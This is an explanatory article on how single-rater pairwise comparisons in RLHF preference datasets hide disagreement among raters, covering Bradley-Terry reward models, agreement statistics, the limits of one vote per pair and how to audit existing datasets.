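# Single-rater pairwise comparisons and the disagreement they hide

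## How preference comparisons are collected and used

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on books and web pages makes it fluent, but its replies may still be rude, evasive or wrong. Developers therefore add a stage in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

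In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems or two tones of voice. He adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. But without a right answer to compare with, the main check on one person's choice is another person's choice, and many preference datasets hold only one choice for each pair of responses.

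A *rater* is a person who judges model responses for a dataset (papers also say annotator, labeler or crowdworker). A *response pair* is two responses to the same prompt that a rater sees together, and a *vote* is one rater's choice between them. A *single-rater design* collects exactly one vote on each response pair, while *repeated labelling* collects votes from several raters on the same pair.

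### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a dying parent a painful truth. Response A advises telling the parent, while response B advises silence. Both are kind, well written and factually accurate. Suppose 70% of the rater population, meaning everyone the project might have hired to judge responses, would choose A.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how raters compared responses while chatting with a model through a web page. After each message, the page showed two responses, and the rater chose the more helpful and honest one before continuing the conversation. Raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal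 weight, so a moderate preference counted the same as a strong one.

Other projects put the question differently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses at once, yielding 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. According to Lambert, almost everyone still reduces the answers to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

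In a single-rater dataset, the entry for the dying-parent question contains the prompt, the two responses and either "A" or "B". The letter depends on which rater happened to get the question, and is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The entry looks the same as one on which every rater would have agreed.

### How votes train a reward model

Developers rarely train the chatbot on the votes directly in this procedure. They first train a *reward model*, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and response. The standard link between rewards and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

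P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probability, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset, which pushes the reward of each chosen response up relative to the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write responses that receive high rewards.

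The formula has no term for who is voting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that there are no rater effects and that one number captures everything people care about, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. A 70/30 split gives the same gap of 0.85 whether 30% of people firmly prefer B or every person picks B three times in ten. The usual interpretation is closer to the second case, in that it treats each response as having one true strength, which votes reflect with some noise.

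It is less clear how well the trained rewards track real splits in opinion. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on their helpfulness data was very well calibrated: when it predicted a 70% chance that raters would prefer a response, they chose it about 70% of the time. That is an average over many pairs, so predictions for individual pairs can still be far off. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at pairs that several raters had judged. Their Bradley-Terry reward models favoured one response about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual vote.

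### Support share and disagreement rate

The *support share*, p, is the share of the rater population that would choose the first response of a pair. For the dying-parent pair, with A listed first, p = 0.7. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) define the same quantity for a model's users and treat it as what a reward model should predict. They note that this is difficult because developers do not know in advance what future users would prefer.

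The *disagreement rate* is the chance that two randomly drawn raters choose differently on the same pair. On the dying-parent pair, the first rater picks A and the second picks B with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reverse is equally likely, so the disagreement rate is 0.42. In general, if raters cannot declare a tie, the rate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater picks A.

| Support share of the more popular response | Disagreement rate |
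|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0 |

The disagreement rate changes little when raters are split close to evenly. A 60/40 split produces almost as much disagreement as an even one, and two raters looking at the dying-parent pair will disagree nearly half the time, even though a clear majority prefers A.

Both quantities are specific to the raters and the instructions they were given. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, whose choices also reflected the written instructions and being paid. Instructions could plausibly matter a good deal for the example here. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful". They meant the assistant's honesty, not the user's, but a rater with that sentence in mind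 might well judge advice to keep quiet less favorably.

A *moral comparison* is a pair of responses where the choice depends more on values than on facts or writing quality. The dying-parent pair is one because its two responses are equally accurate and well written. Real pairs are less controlled. If response B had also misdescribed the parent's illness, some raters would have picked A for that reason alone, and the votes would be weaker evidence of raters' views on honesty towards the dying.

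### Why a moral split differs from an arithmetic one

Suppose a second prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" One response gives the correct answer, 408, and the other gives 398. If hurried raters again split 70/30, the support share and the disagreement rate are the same as before, but the 30% who chose 398 have made a mistake, since anyone can work out the product.

Collecting more votes reduces errors when raters make mistakes independently. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. A project can then keep the majority answer as an *aggregated label* and drop the individual votes with little loss. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, so their own judgments were something close to an answer key. Taking the most common vote among three raters raised agreement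 with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The same calculation gives the same numbers for the dying parent example, but they mean something different. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority of eleven raters will choose A 92% of the time. The extra votes establish only that most people prefer A. The other 30% would still choose B, and combining the votes into a single label discards the only record of their preference.

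*Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) distinguishes annotation errors from other differences in labels, which it calls human label variation. An error has an invalid cause, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, and better training or clearer guidelines can reduce it. Human label variation comes from real ambiguity and from differences between people, and the paper argues that projects should not try to remove it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

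Evidence suggests that most disagreement in preference data does not come from error. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in two datasets with several votes per pair and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Differences in taste about length were more common, at 38% and 44%. This is good evidence against treating disagreement as carelessness, but only indirect evidence about morals, because most of these raters disagreed about length, formatting and what the prompt meant. Safety, the category closest to a moral dispute, was a factor in 16% of the disagreements in one dataset and none in the other.

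Padmakumar and colleagues measured how well a popular reward model's predictions correlated with estimated public preference on two kinds of prompt. The correlation was 0.80 on 44 response pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer, and 0.57 on 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers. One would expect a lower correlation on the second kind, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is small and public preference was estimated from three people's guesses about how ten others would choose.

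A vote for the less popular answer is probably a slip on the multiplication question but probably an opinion on the question about the dying parent. People misclick on hard questions too, so not every dissenting vote on a moral comparison is a considered one.

### Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement

When several raters have judged the same pairs, researchers usually summarise the result with an agreement statistic. Suppose two raters each vote on the same ten response pairs, with these results:

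| | Rater 2 picks the first response | Rater 2 picks the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the first response | 5 | 2 |
| Rater 1 picks the second response | 1 | 2 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs on which the two votes match, here (5 + 2) / 10 = 70%. This is weaker agreement than it may seem, because two people choosing at random between two options would match half the time. Chance-corrected statistics measure how much the raters agree beyond what chance would produce.

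*Cohen's kappa* estimates chance agreement from how often each rater picks each response. Rater 1 picked the first response 70% of the time and rater 2 picked it 60% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, they would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. They actually agreed 70% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

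*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It pools all the votes, so it can handle any number of raters and missing judgments. Observed disagreement is 3 in 10, or 0.30. Expected disagreement is the probability that two votes drawn at random from the pool differ. Of the 20 votes, 13 went to the first response and 7 to the second, so this probability is 2 × 13 × 7 / (20 × 19) = 0.48. Alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.48, or about 0.37.

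If a project shuffles which response comes first and allows no ties, raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so a chance-corrected score is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. Ouyang and colleagues called their agreement rates "quite high". The rate among the raters who produced their training data was 72.6%, or about 0.45 after correction. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their raters and Anthropic's researchers, or about 0.26 after correction. The baseline also depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time, but they were choosing among four responses, where random picks would match 25% of the time.

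An average can also hide how disagreement is distributed across pairs. Raw agreement of 72.6% corresponds to an average disagreement rate of about 27%, which would arise either if raters split 84/16 on every pair or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%.

Agreement between raters can't be calculated from one vote per pair. Raw agreement requires at least two votes on the same pair. Kappa and alpha also adjust for the agreement expected by chance, which can be estimated from single votes because they show how often raters pick the first response overall. But both statistics still require pairs with more than one vote to measure how often raters actually agree. When a project that mostly uses one rater per pair reports agreement, the figure has to come from pairs that more than one person judged, such as the shared pool that Stiennon and colleagues kept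 for calibrating raters.

### Why projects settle for one vote

Cost is the reason researchers give most plainly for using one rater per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons", and conceded that repeated labelling could have shown where contractors disagreed. Collecting human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

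With a fixed budget, each second vote on an old pair means one fewer vote for a new pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one vote per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, though they knew that combining votes would make each label more reliable. Bai and colleagues similarly hoped that a varied dataset would serve them about as well as a smaller one that they had checked and filtered more intensively.

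Both reasons often rest on the assumption that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise, which Xu and colleagues describe as a decades-old habit in language research. Under that assumption, a second vote makes the label only slightly more reliable, so collecting one vote per pair is sensible. That may well be true for multiplication problems. On the dying-parent pair, a second vote could reveal that people disagree, and a project that skips it may find it hard to add later. Padmakumar and colleagues judged the cost of going back to human raters for existing datasets prohibitive, and had a language model generate ten artificial votes per pair instead.

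## Working out what one vote per pair can and cannot show

The votes in a single-rater dataset, even hundreds of thousands of them, contain almost no evidence by themselves of how much raters disagree. Combining them with the text of the prompts and responses can provide more evidence, but only under conditions that are hard to check without a second vote on at least some pairs.

### Two datasets that produce the same votes

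Suppose two projects each have 10,000 response pairs and randomize the order within each pair. In the unanimous dataset, all raters agree on every pair, and their preferred response comes first about half the time. In the split dataset, the rater population is evenly divided on every pair. Each project collects one vote per pair.

In the unanimous dataset, the vote on a given pair goes to the first response with probability 1/2, because shuffling is equally likely to put the favourite first or second. In the split dataset the probability is also 1/2, because a randomly drawn rater is equally likely to prefer either response. Votes on different pairs are independent in both datasets, so any particular sequence of 10,000 votes has probability (1/2)^10,000 in either one. No calculation on the votes alone can therefore distinguish the datasets, and collecting more pairs would not help.

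A second vote on each pair, from another randomly drawn rater, separates them immediately:

| Votes on a pair | Unanimous dataset | Split dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the first response | 50% | 25% |
| One for each response | 0% | 50% |
| Both for the second response | 50% | 25% |
| Raw agreement | 100% | 50% |

A single disagreement rules out the unanimous dataset. Agreement on ten pairs in a row nearly rules out the split one, which would produce such a run about once in a thousand tries. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a version with biased coins. If someone flips many coins twice each and the four outcomes turn up equally often, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because much variation in their biases would produce extra double heads and double tails.

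The average disagreement rate is 0 in the unanimous dataset and 0.5 in the split one, the lowest and highest possible values. The single votes fit these two values and every value in between equally well.

### What each further vote adds

In a real dataset the support share p varies from pair to pair. Write p̄ for its average and Var(p) for its variance across pairs. The disagreement rate on one pair is 2p − 2p², and the average of p² is p̄² + Var(p), so

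average disagreement rate = 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2Var(p)

One vote per pair gives an estimate of p̄ and no information about Var(p). The variance could be 0, if every pair splits in the same proportion, or as large as p̄(1 − p̄), if every pair is unanimous. The average disagreement rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 2p̄(1 − p̄).

Shuffling the order of the responses makes that range as wide as possible, because it fixes p̄ at 0.5 in advance, apart from any habit raters have of favouring whichever response comes first. The project therefore already knows the only quantity that single votes identify. An analyst can do better by ordering the responses by content. Suppose the analyst puts the response that advises honesty first in every pair about telling hard truths. If 95% of the votes go to honesty, the average disagreement rate on those pairs cannot exceed 0.095. If 70% do, it could be anywhere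 from 0 to 0.42. Very lopsided votes on a well-defined group of pairs can show that raters mostly agree, but single votes alone can never show that they disagree.

Collecting two votes per pair makes it possible to estimate the variance of p across pairs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, both votes go to the first response on 350, both go to the second on 350, and the votes split on 300. The share of pairs with both votes for the first response, here 0.35, is an unbiased estimate of the average of p². With p̄ = 0.5, the estimated variance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The estimated average disagreement rate is 2p̄(1 − p̄) minus twice the variance, or 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, which equals the share of pairs with split votes.

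Collecting k votes per pair identifies the first k moments of the support share p, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. Statisticians call this set-up a binomial mixture. Each pair has its own p, and the chance that exactly j of its k votes go to the first response is (k choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j). Multiplied out, that expression contains no power of p above the k-th, so two datasets with the same first k moments produce the same pattern of votes, however many pairs they contain. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, trace the result to a 1963 paper by Teicher. They note that it affects psychological testing, where each person answers a small, fixed number of questions, just as each pair here receives a small number of votes.

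Like raw agreement, the average does not show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. The 300 mixed pairs above could come from a split of about 82/18 on every pair, or from unanimity on 40% of the pairs and an even split on the other 60%. A designer would want to know which, because only the second case has a distinct set of contested questions.

| Outcome | 82/18 on every pair | 40% unanimous, 60% evenly split |
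|---|---|---|
| Two votes: they differ | 30% | 30% |
| Three votes: all agree | 55% | 55% |
| Four votes: all agree | 44.5% | 47.5% |
| Four votes: three against one | 42% | 30% |
| Four votes: two against two | 13.5% | 22.5% |

When responses are shuffled, a third vote per pair does not help show whether disagreement is concentrated. Each response is equally likely to come first, so the support shares are spread symmetrically around one half, and the third moment follows from the first two. A third vote still makes the estimate of average disagreement more precise. To find out whether disagreement is concentrated, the project needs some pairs with four votes, unless it re-sorts the responses by content or can assume something in advance about the shape of the distribution of support shares.

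Such assumptions can help a lot. *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (2012) reports that if the pairs fall into only m kinds, each with its own support share, 2m − 1 votes per pair are enough to recover each kind's share and frequency. That is three votes for two kinds and five for three. The limits are stricter without any assumption about how support shares are distributed. Tian and colleagues prove that for some datasets, no method using t votes per pair can have an expected error below 1/(4t), even with unlimited pairs. They measure error as the average distance the estimated support shares would have to shift to match the true ones, so the limit is 12.5 percentage points for two votes and 5 for five.

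Their paper also warns against simply plotting a histogram of each pair's vote share. With few votes per pair, the histogram looks far more polarised than the population is. In the split dataset with two votes per pair, half of the pairs would appear unanimous although none is. Their method works from the moments instead. Given enough pairs, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of votes per pair, while the raw histogram's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

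These results all assume that each vote comes from a rater newly drawn from the population. If the same two people judge every pair, their agreement rate describes only those two people. The results also don't explain why raters split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish firm opposing views from indifference or from raters who waver.

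### What a model can learn from similar pairs

The argument so far uses only the votes, but a reward model also takes the prompts and responses as input. The best defence of single-rater designs relies on this. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 differently worded pairs about whether to tell a dying relative a painful truth. Each pair has one vote, and 700 of the votes favour telling. A model that treats the pairs as alike can predict 70% support for telling on each one. If the pairs really are alike, 70% is the correct support share for each.

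Text can even help distinguish the two invented datasets. If everyone in the unanimous dataset always prefers the more honest response, a model could learn that pattern from single votes and then predict every new vote correctly. In the split dataset, no model could predict more than half of new votes correctly, except by luck.

Accuracy on new votes therefore sets an upper limit on disagreement. The best prediction for any pair is the majority's choice, which matches a new vote with probability equal to the majority's share of raters. If a model correctly predicts 90% of new single votes, the average minority is at most 10% of raters, and the average disagreement rate is at most 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Low accuracy does not establish high disagreement, because the raters may disagree or the model may have missed the pattern.

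On real data the ceiling tends to be high. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a reward model on the helpfulness half of Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset. The model picked the rater's choice on 72.6% of test pairs. By the same arithmetic, the average disagreement rate on those pairs is at most about 0.40, which excludes very little because the rate can never exceed 0.50.

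A theorem in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) supports the defence. The researchers study the probability that one response beats another given the prompt, which is the support share when each vote comes from a randomly drawn rater. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus the average mismatch between the true and predicted probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The loss is lowest when the predictions equal the support shares, and the proof does not require two votes on the same pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, single votes recover the support share of every kind of pair the data cover, provided some set of Bradley-Terry rewards can express those shares.

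Moral disagreement can break that last requirement. Suppose the dying-parent prompt has three responses, which advise telling the parent, dropping a hint, and staying silent. If 70% of raters rank them in that order and 30% rank them in reverse, every pair splits 70/30. No set of rewards can reproduce this. If the reward gap between telling and hinting predicts a 70% preference for telling, and an equal gap separates hinting from silence, the two gaps add up to predict 84% for telling over silence. When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. All three predictions are wrong, and more votes would not improve them.

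Pukdee and colleagues showed the effect with simulated preferences. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry rewards could express the true preferences, and 6.6 points when they could not. The problem arises only when a prompt has at least three responses, since a single pair can always have its own reward gap. It therefore matters more for designs like InstructGPT's, where raters ranked several responses at once, than for datasets with one pair per prompt.

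### How borrowing from similar pairs goes wrong

A model can estimate a pair's support share from votes on similar pairs only if there are enough of them. With 1,000 similar pairs, an estimated share of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With ten, the standard error is 14 points, which makes a 70/30 split hard to distinguish from an even one. A general-purpose dataset could easily have only a handful of pairs on a given moral question, so the model would have to use less similar pairs.

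Two results suggest that this borrowing works less well when the new prompts differ more from the training prompts. Padmakumar and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with estimated public preference on prompts with several good answers. The correlation was 0.69 for prompts from datasets used to train the model and 0.25 for prompts from other datasets, though there were only 34 pairs in the second group. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82% accuracy, while models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which put more weight on safety, reached 74% and 75%. The test labels came from another reward model, so the experiment measures how well training transfers between kinds of prompt, not how well the models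 match people. In simulations, they also found that responses with similar rewards are the hardest to rank correctly from limited data, and evenly contested pairs have similar rewards.

The model also has to account for whatever makes pairs different. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 prompts about dying relatives mention that the relative has asked not to be told. Every rater prefers silence on those 300 and telling on the other 700. A model that doesn't account for the request will predict a 70% chance that a rater prefers telling on every pair. The true disagreement rate is 0 on every pair, but the model's predictions imply a rate of 0.42.

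A calibration check would not catch this mistake. The model is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 70% of the votes go to telling among the pairs where it predicts 70%. This is the same problem as with the two invented datasets, but within a group of pairs that receive the same prediction. The good calibration that Bai and colleagues reported therefore cannot rule out this mistake. A calibrated model that misses relevant details will overstate disagreement on average, while an overconfident model may understate it. Checking calibration against single votes detects only the overconfidence.

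Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and the observed votes is the sum of two parts. The first is the model's real error, the squared difference between its predictions and the true support shares. The second is noise from having few votes, which equals the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of votes per pair, where p is a pair's true support share.

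A model that predicts 50% on every pair has an average squared difference of 0.25 from single votes in both invented datasets. All of this is noise in the split dataset, where the model's predictions are perfect, and all of it is error in the unanimous dataset, where the votes have no noise. The noise does not depend on the model, so single votes can still show which of two models is better and are still sensible to train on. They cannot show how far the better model is from the truth. Second votes on a random sample of pairs can, because the noise in a single vote is exactly half the rate at which two votes disagree.

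Finally, the raters whose votes the model combines need to be comparable. Suppose two teams each judge half of the 1,000 pairs. One team's instructions stress honesty, and 90% of its raters favour telling. The other team's instructions stress kindness, and 50% do. The model predicts 70%, which matches neither team. The problem is worse if the first team judges only prompts about parents and the second only prompts about friends. The model will then predict more support for honesty towards parents than towards friends, even though the difference comes entirely from the instructions.

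Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the model's input. Two of their main examples are the rater's identity and the criterion raters were told to apply. They prove that when a project compares every pair of responses equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by *Borda count*, a response's average probability of beating each of the others.

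The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so their votes train the chatbot to leave it out. Most users get a slightly more relevant answer, while poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. Repeated labelling would show that a minority wants the information, but not how much more that minority has at stake. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited votes on every pair.

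### Tests on trained reward models

If reward models recovered support shares in practice, they would give smaller reward gaps to contested pairs than to pairs on which raters agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the two datasets whose disagreements they had sorted by cause. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model Meta released in 2024, and evaluated them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every individual vote.

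The researchers then ranked pairs from smallest reward gap to largest and measured how well the ranking picked out contested pairs, meaning those with strongly opposed votes. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks above a randomly chosen uncontested one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
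| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained on which response won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on the spread of votes | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier trained on the spread of 1–5 ratings | – | 0.648 |

All four Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance. They still matched individual raters' choices about 65% to 68% of the time, roughly as often as the best alternatives in the table, so they were not simply bad models. Two larger reward models from other developers, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

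A small reward gap can have more than one cause. Two responses may be so alike that raters have no preference, or so different that raters take opposite sides. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict raters' numerical scores gave an average gap of 1.57 where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for agreement.

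This is fairly strong evidence that the usual training method does not find contested pairs. The models even had an advantage that a single-rater project would lack, because each training pair had several votes. The result does not refute the theorem about unlimited data. Ten thousand pairs is a small dataset, and larger or newer reward models might do better. Most of the disagreements were not about morals, so the result for moral comparisons could differ in either direction.

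The other models in the table predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the mean-and-variance version, which assigns each response an average reward and a spread around it. A project can train this version on single votes because it needs only the winner of each comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it identified contested pairs a little better than chance, but it chose the response that raters preferred only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. The versions that learned from the spread of votes did better on both measures, but they need more than one vote per pair in at least the training data.

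Siththaranjan and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result from HH-RLHF. Raters had judged half of the dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the reward model did not receive the criterion. The researchers calculated r², the proportion of the variation in predicted rewards that the text accounts for, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. With only one vote per pair, they could therefore detect that the model was missing information.

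The predicted spread was also useful. The researchers compared safe responses with harmful ones that users had extracted through trick prompts. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Another model predicted a full distribution of rewards for each response. When the researchers scored responses by the lowest 1% of that distribution, the harmful response scored higher 13% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower than the standard model's.

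The size of r² is harder to interpret than the drop. On the same helpfulness data, a second model that made different assumptions about the shape of the distribution gave 0.63 instead of 0.89. A 70% prediction can come from a small gap in average reward with little spread or from a large gap with a wide spread. One vote on a pair cannot show which, so the answer depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment also used two deliberately different sets of instructions, and that difference may be much easier to detect than disagreement among raters who follow the same instructions. The researchers did not compare the predicted spread with repeated votes.

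Halpern and colleagues tried to build reward models that reflect divided opinion. They trained several reward models and weighted them so that the weighted share of models favouring a response matched the share of raters who favoured it. For this they needed to observe how raters split on each pair. A single-rater dataset would have given them a 100/0 split on every pair, so they used only datasets in which every comparison had more than one judgment. They found four suitable public datasets, with averages of 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair. In one of them, the judgments came from models instead of people.

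In their experiments, combinations of two to four reward models usually matched the observed splits on new prompts better than any single model could if it always predicted the preferred response with certainty. That is a low bar. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70/30 split, and the comparison does not show that a combination would beat a well-calibrated Bradley-Terry model. Matching the splits also does not show which raters are on each side. If raters divide 70/30 on both the dying-parent pair and a pair about reporting a friend's crime, the two minorities may be the same people or may not overlap at all. Collecting more votes per pair would settle this only if the project also recorded which rater cast each vote.

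## Checking how many raters judged each pair in an existing dataset

A single vote per pair cannot show how much raters disagree, so anyone assessing an existing preference dataset should first find out how many votes each pair received. They should then check what the developer did with those votes, and whether the two responses differed enough for raters' values to affect the choice.

### Counting the votes on each pair

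Papers often leave out the number of raters per item. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,667 annotation tasks described in 1,603 papers from major language-research venues. The papers stated the number of raters per item for 68.9% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 63.2% in 2022–2025. Between the same two periods, the share of tasks with a stated total number of raters rose from 49.5% to 68.4%.

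The drop in the first figure may not mean much. A language model extracted the data, and in a hand-checked sample it was right about the number of raters per item on only 69% of tasks. Two people agreed with each other about as often. The survey also covers every kind of annotation, and only 13% of its tasks asked for comparisons or preferences. Still, a good share of papers on preference datasets will probably leave the number out.

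You can't tell how many raters judged each pair from a dataset's total number of raters. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had 115 raters, and PRISM, a 2024 dataset about values and culture, had 1,500. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the Meta paper that introduces the Community Alignment dataset, reports that both have one rater per prompt.

If the paper doesn't report how many raters judged each pair, an auditor can group the rows that have the same prompt and the same two responses, in either order, and count the distinct raters in each group. In a multi-turn conversation, the prompt includes all the earlier messages, so two people who type the same third question after different openings have not judged the same pair.

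A dataset can have many comparisons per prompt and still have only one rater per pair, so counting rows doesn't show how many people judged each pair. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine responses produced 36 pairs, all reflecting one person's judgment. A rater who picks a favourite from four responses produces three pairs, the favourite against each of the others.

An auditor should report the number of raters per pair as a distribution, since an average can mislead. If 10% of pairs have eleven votes and the rest have one, the average is two votes per pair, but 90% of pairs have no second vote. The pairs with more than one rater form the dataset's *overlap subset*. The auditor should check its size and the kinds of prompts it contains.

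### Three ways to lose a disagreement

Suppose ten raters could have judged the dying-parent pair from earlier, with seven choosing A (tell the parent) and three choosing B (stay silent). A dataset can lose this split in three ways.

The developer may never have collected the other nine votes. In that case, the entry contains one letter, and the only remedy is to ask more people to judge the pair.

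The developer may have collected all ten votes but released only the majority label, A. The public entry looks the same as in the first case, but the missing votes may still exist. The auditor should look for other versions of the dataset and then ask the developer.

Finally, the developer may have released the ten votes without saying who cast them. An analyst can still estimate the disagreement rate, which is 2 × 7 × 3 / (10 × 9), or 0.47, and Krippendorff's alpha. But they can't compute Cohen's kappa or check whether the same raters are in the minority from one pair to the next. Those analyses require a consistent pseudonym for each rater, but not a real name.

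Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, encountered two of these losses when trying to compare expert raters with crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 offered only aggregated scores for each response, with no rater identities. Yet *Diverging Preferences* reports training reward models on individual HelpSteer2 votes, so at least some researchers had those votes. Anyone auditing HelpSteer2 should record which version they examined.

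Unlike HelpSteer2, PRISM links each rater's choices to a detailed profile, and it includes samples from the United States and Britain balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. But each participant had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same item. Jha attributes the failure of both datasets to discarded rater identities. That explains HelpSteer2's failure, but PRISM kept the identities and fails because it has only one rater per item.

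More participants or longer profiles would not fix this. Suppose religious participants in such a dataset choose the more cautious response 60% of the time and other participants 40%. The gap could reflect their values or the different things the two groups asked about. An analyst can adjust for topic, but that means treating different conversations as alike, which has the same problems as borrowing from similar pairs. If both groups judged the same pairs, different prompts could not explain the gap.

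### Ties, filters and removed raters

The next thing to check is which answers raters could give. Forced choices cannot separate indifference from conflict. A tie option helps, but the formula 2p(1 − p) no longer applies. If 40% of raters choose A, 30% choose B and 30% declare a tie, two random raters give different answers with probability 1 − 0.4² − 0.3² − 0.3² = 0.66. The probability that one chooses A and the other chooses B is 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. Both are valid measures of disagreement, so anyone reporting only one should specify which.

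Ties also matter when someone combines votes. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, so neither group has a majority when its two members differ. Jha tried several rules for settling these splits. The experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% of the 10,461 pairs when a split counted as a tie, and on 29.8% when the rule favoured the first response wherever possible. Because the same votes can produce such different results, an aggregated label is hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind it.

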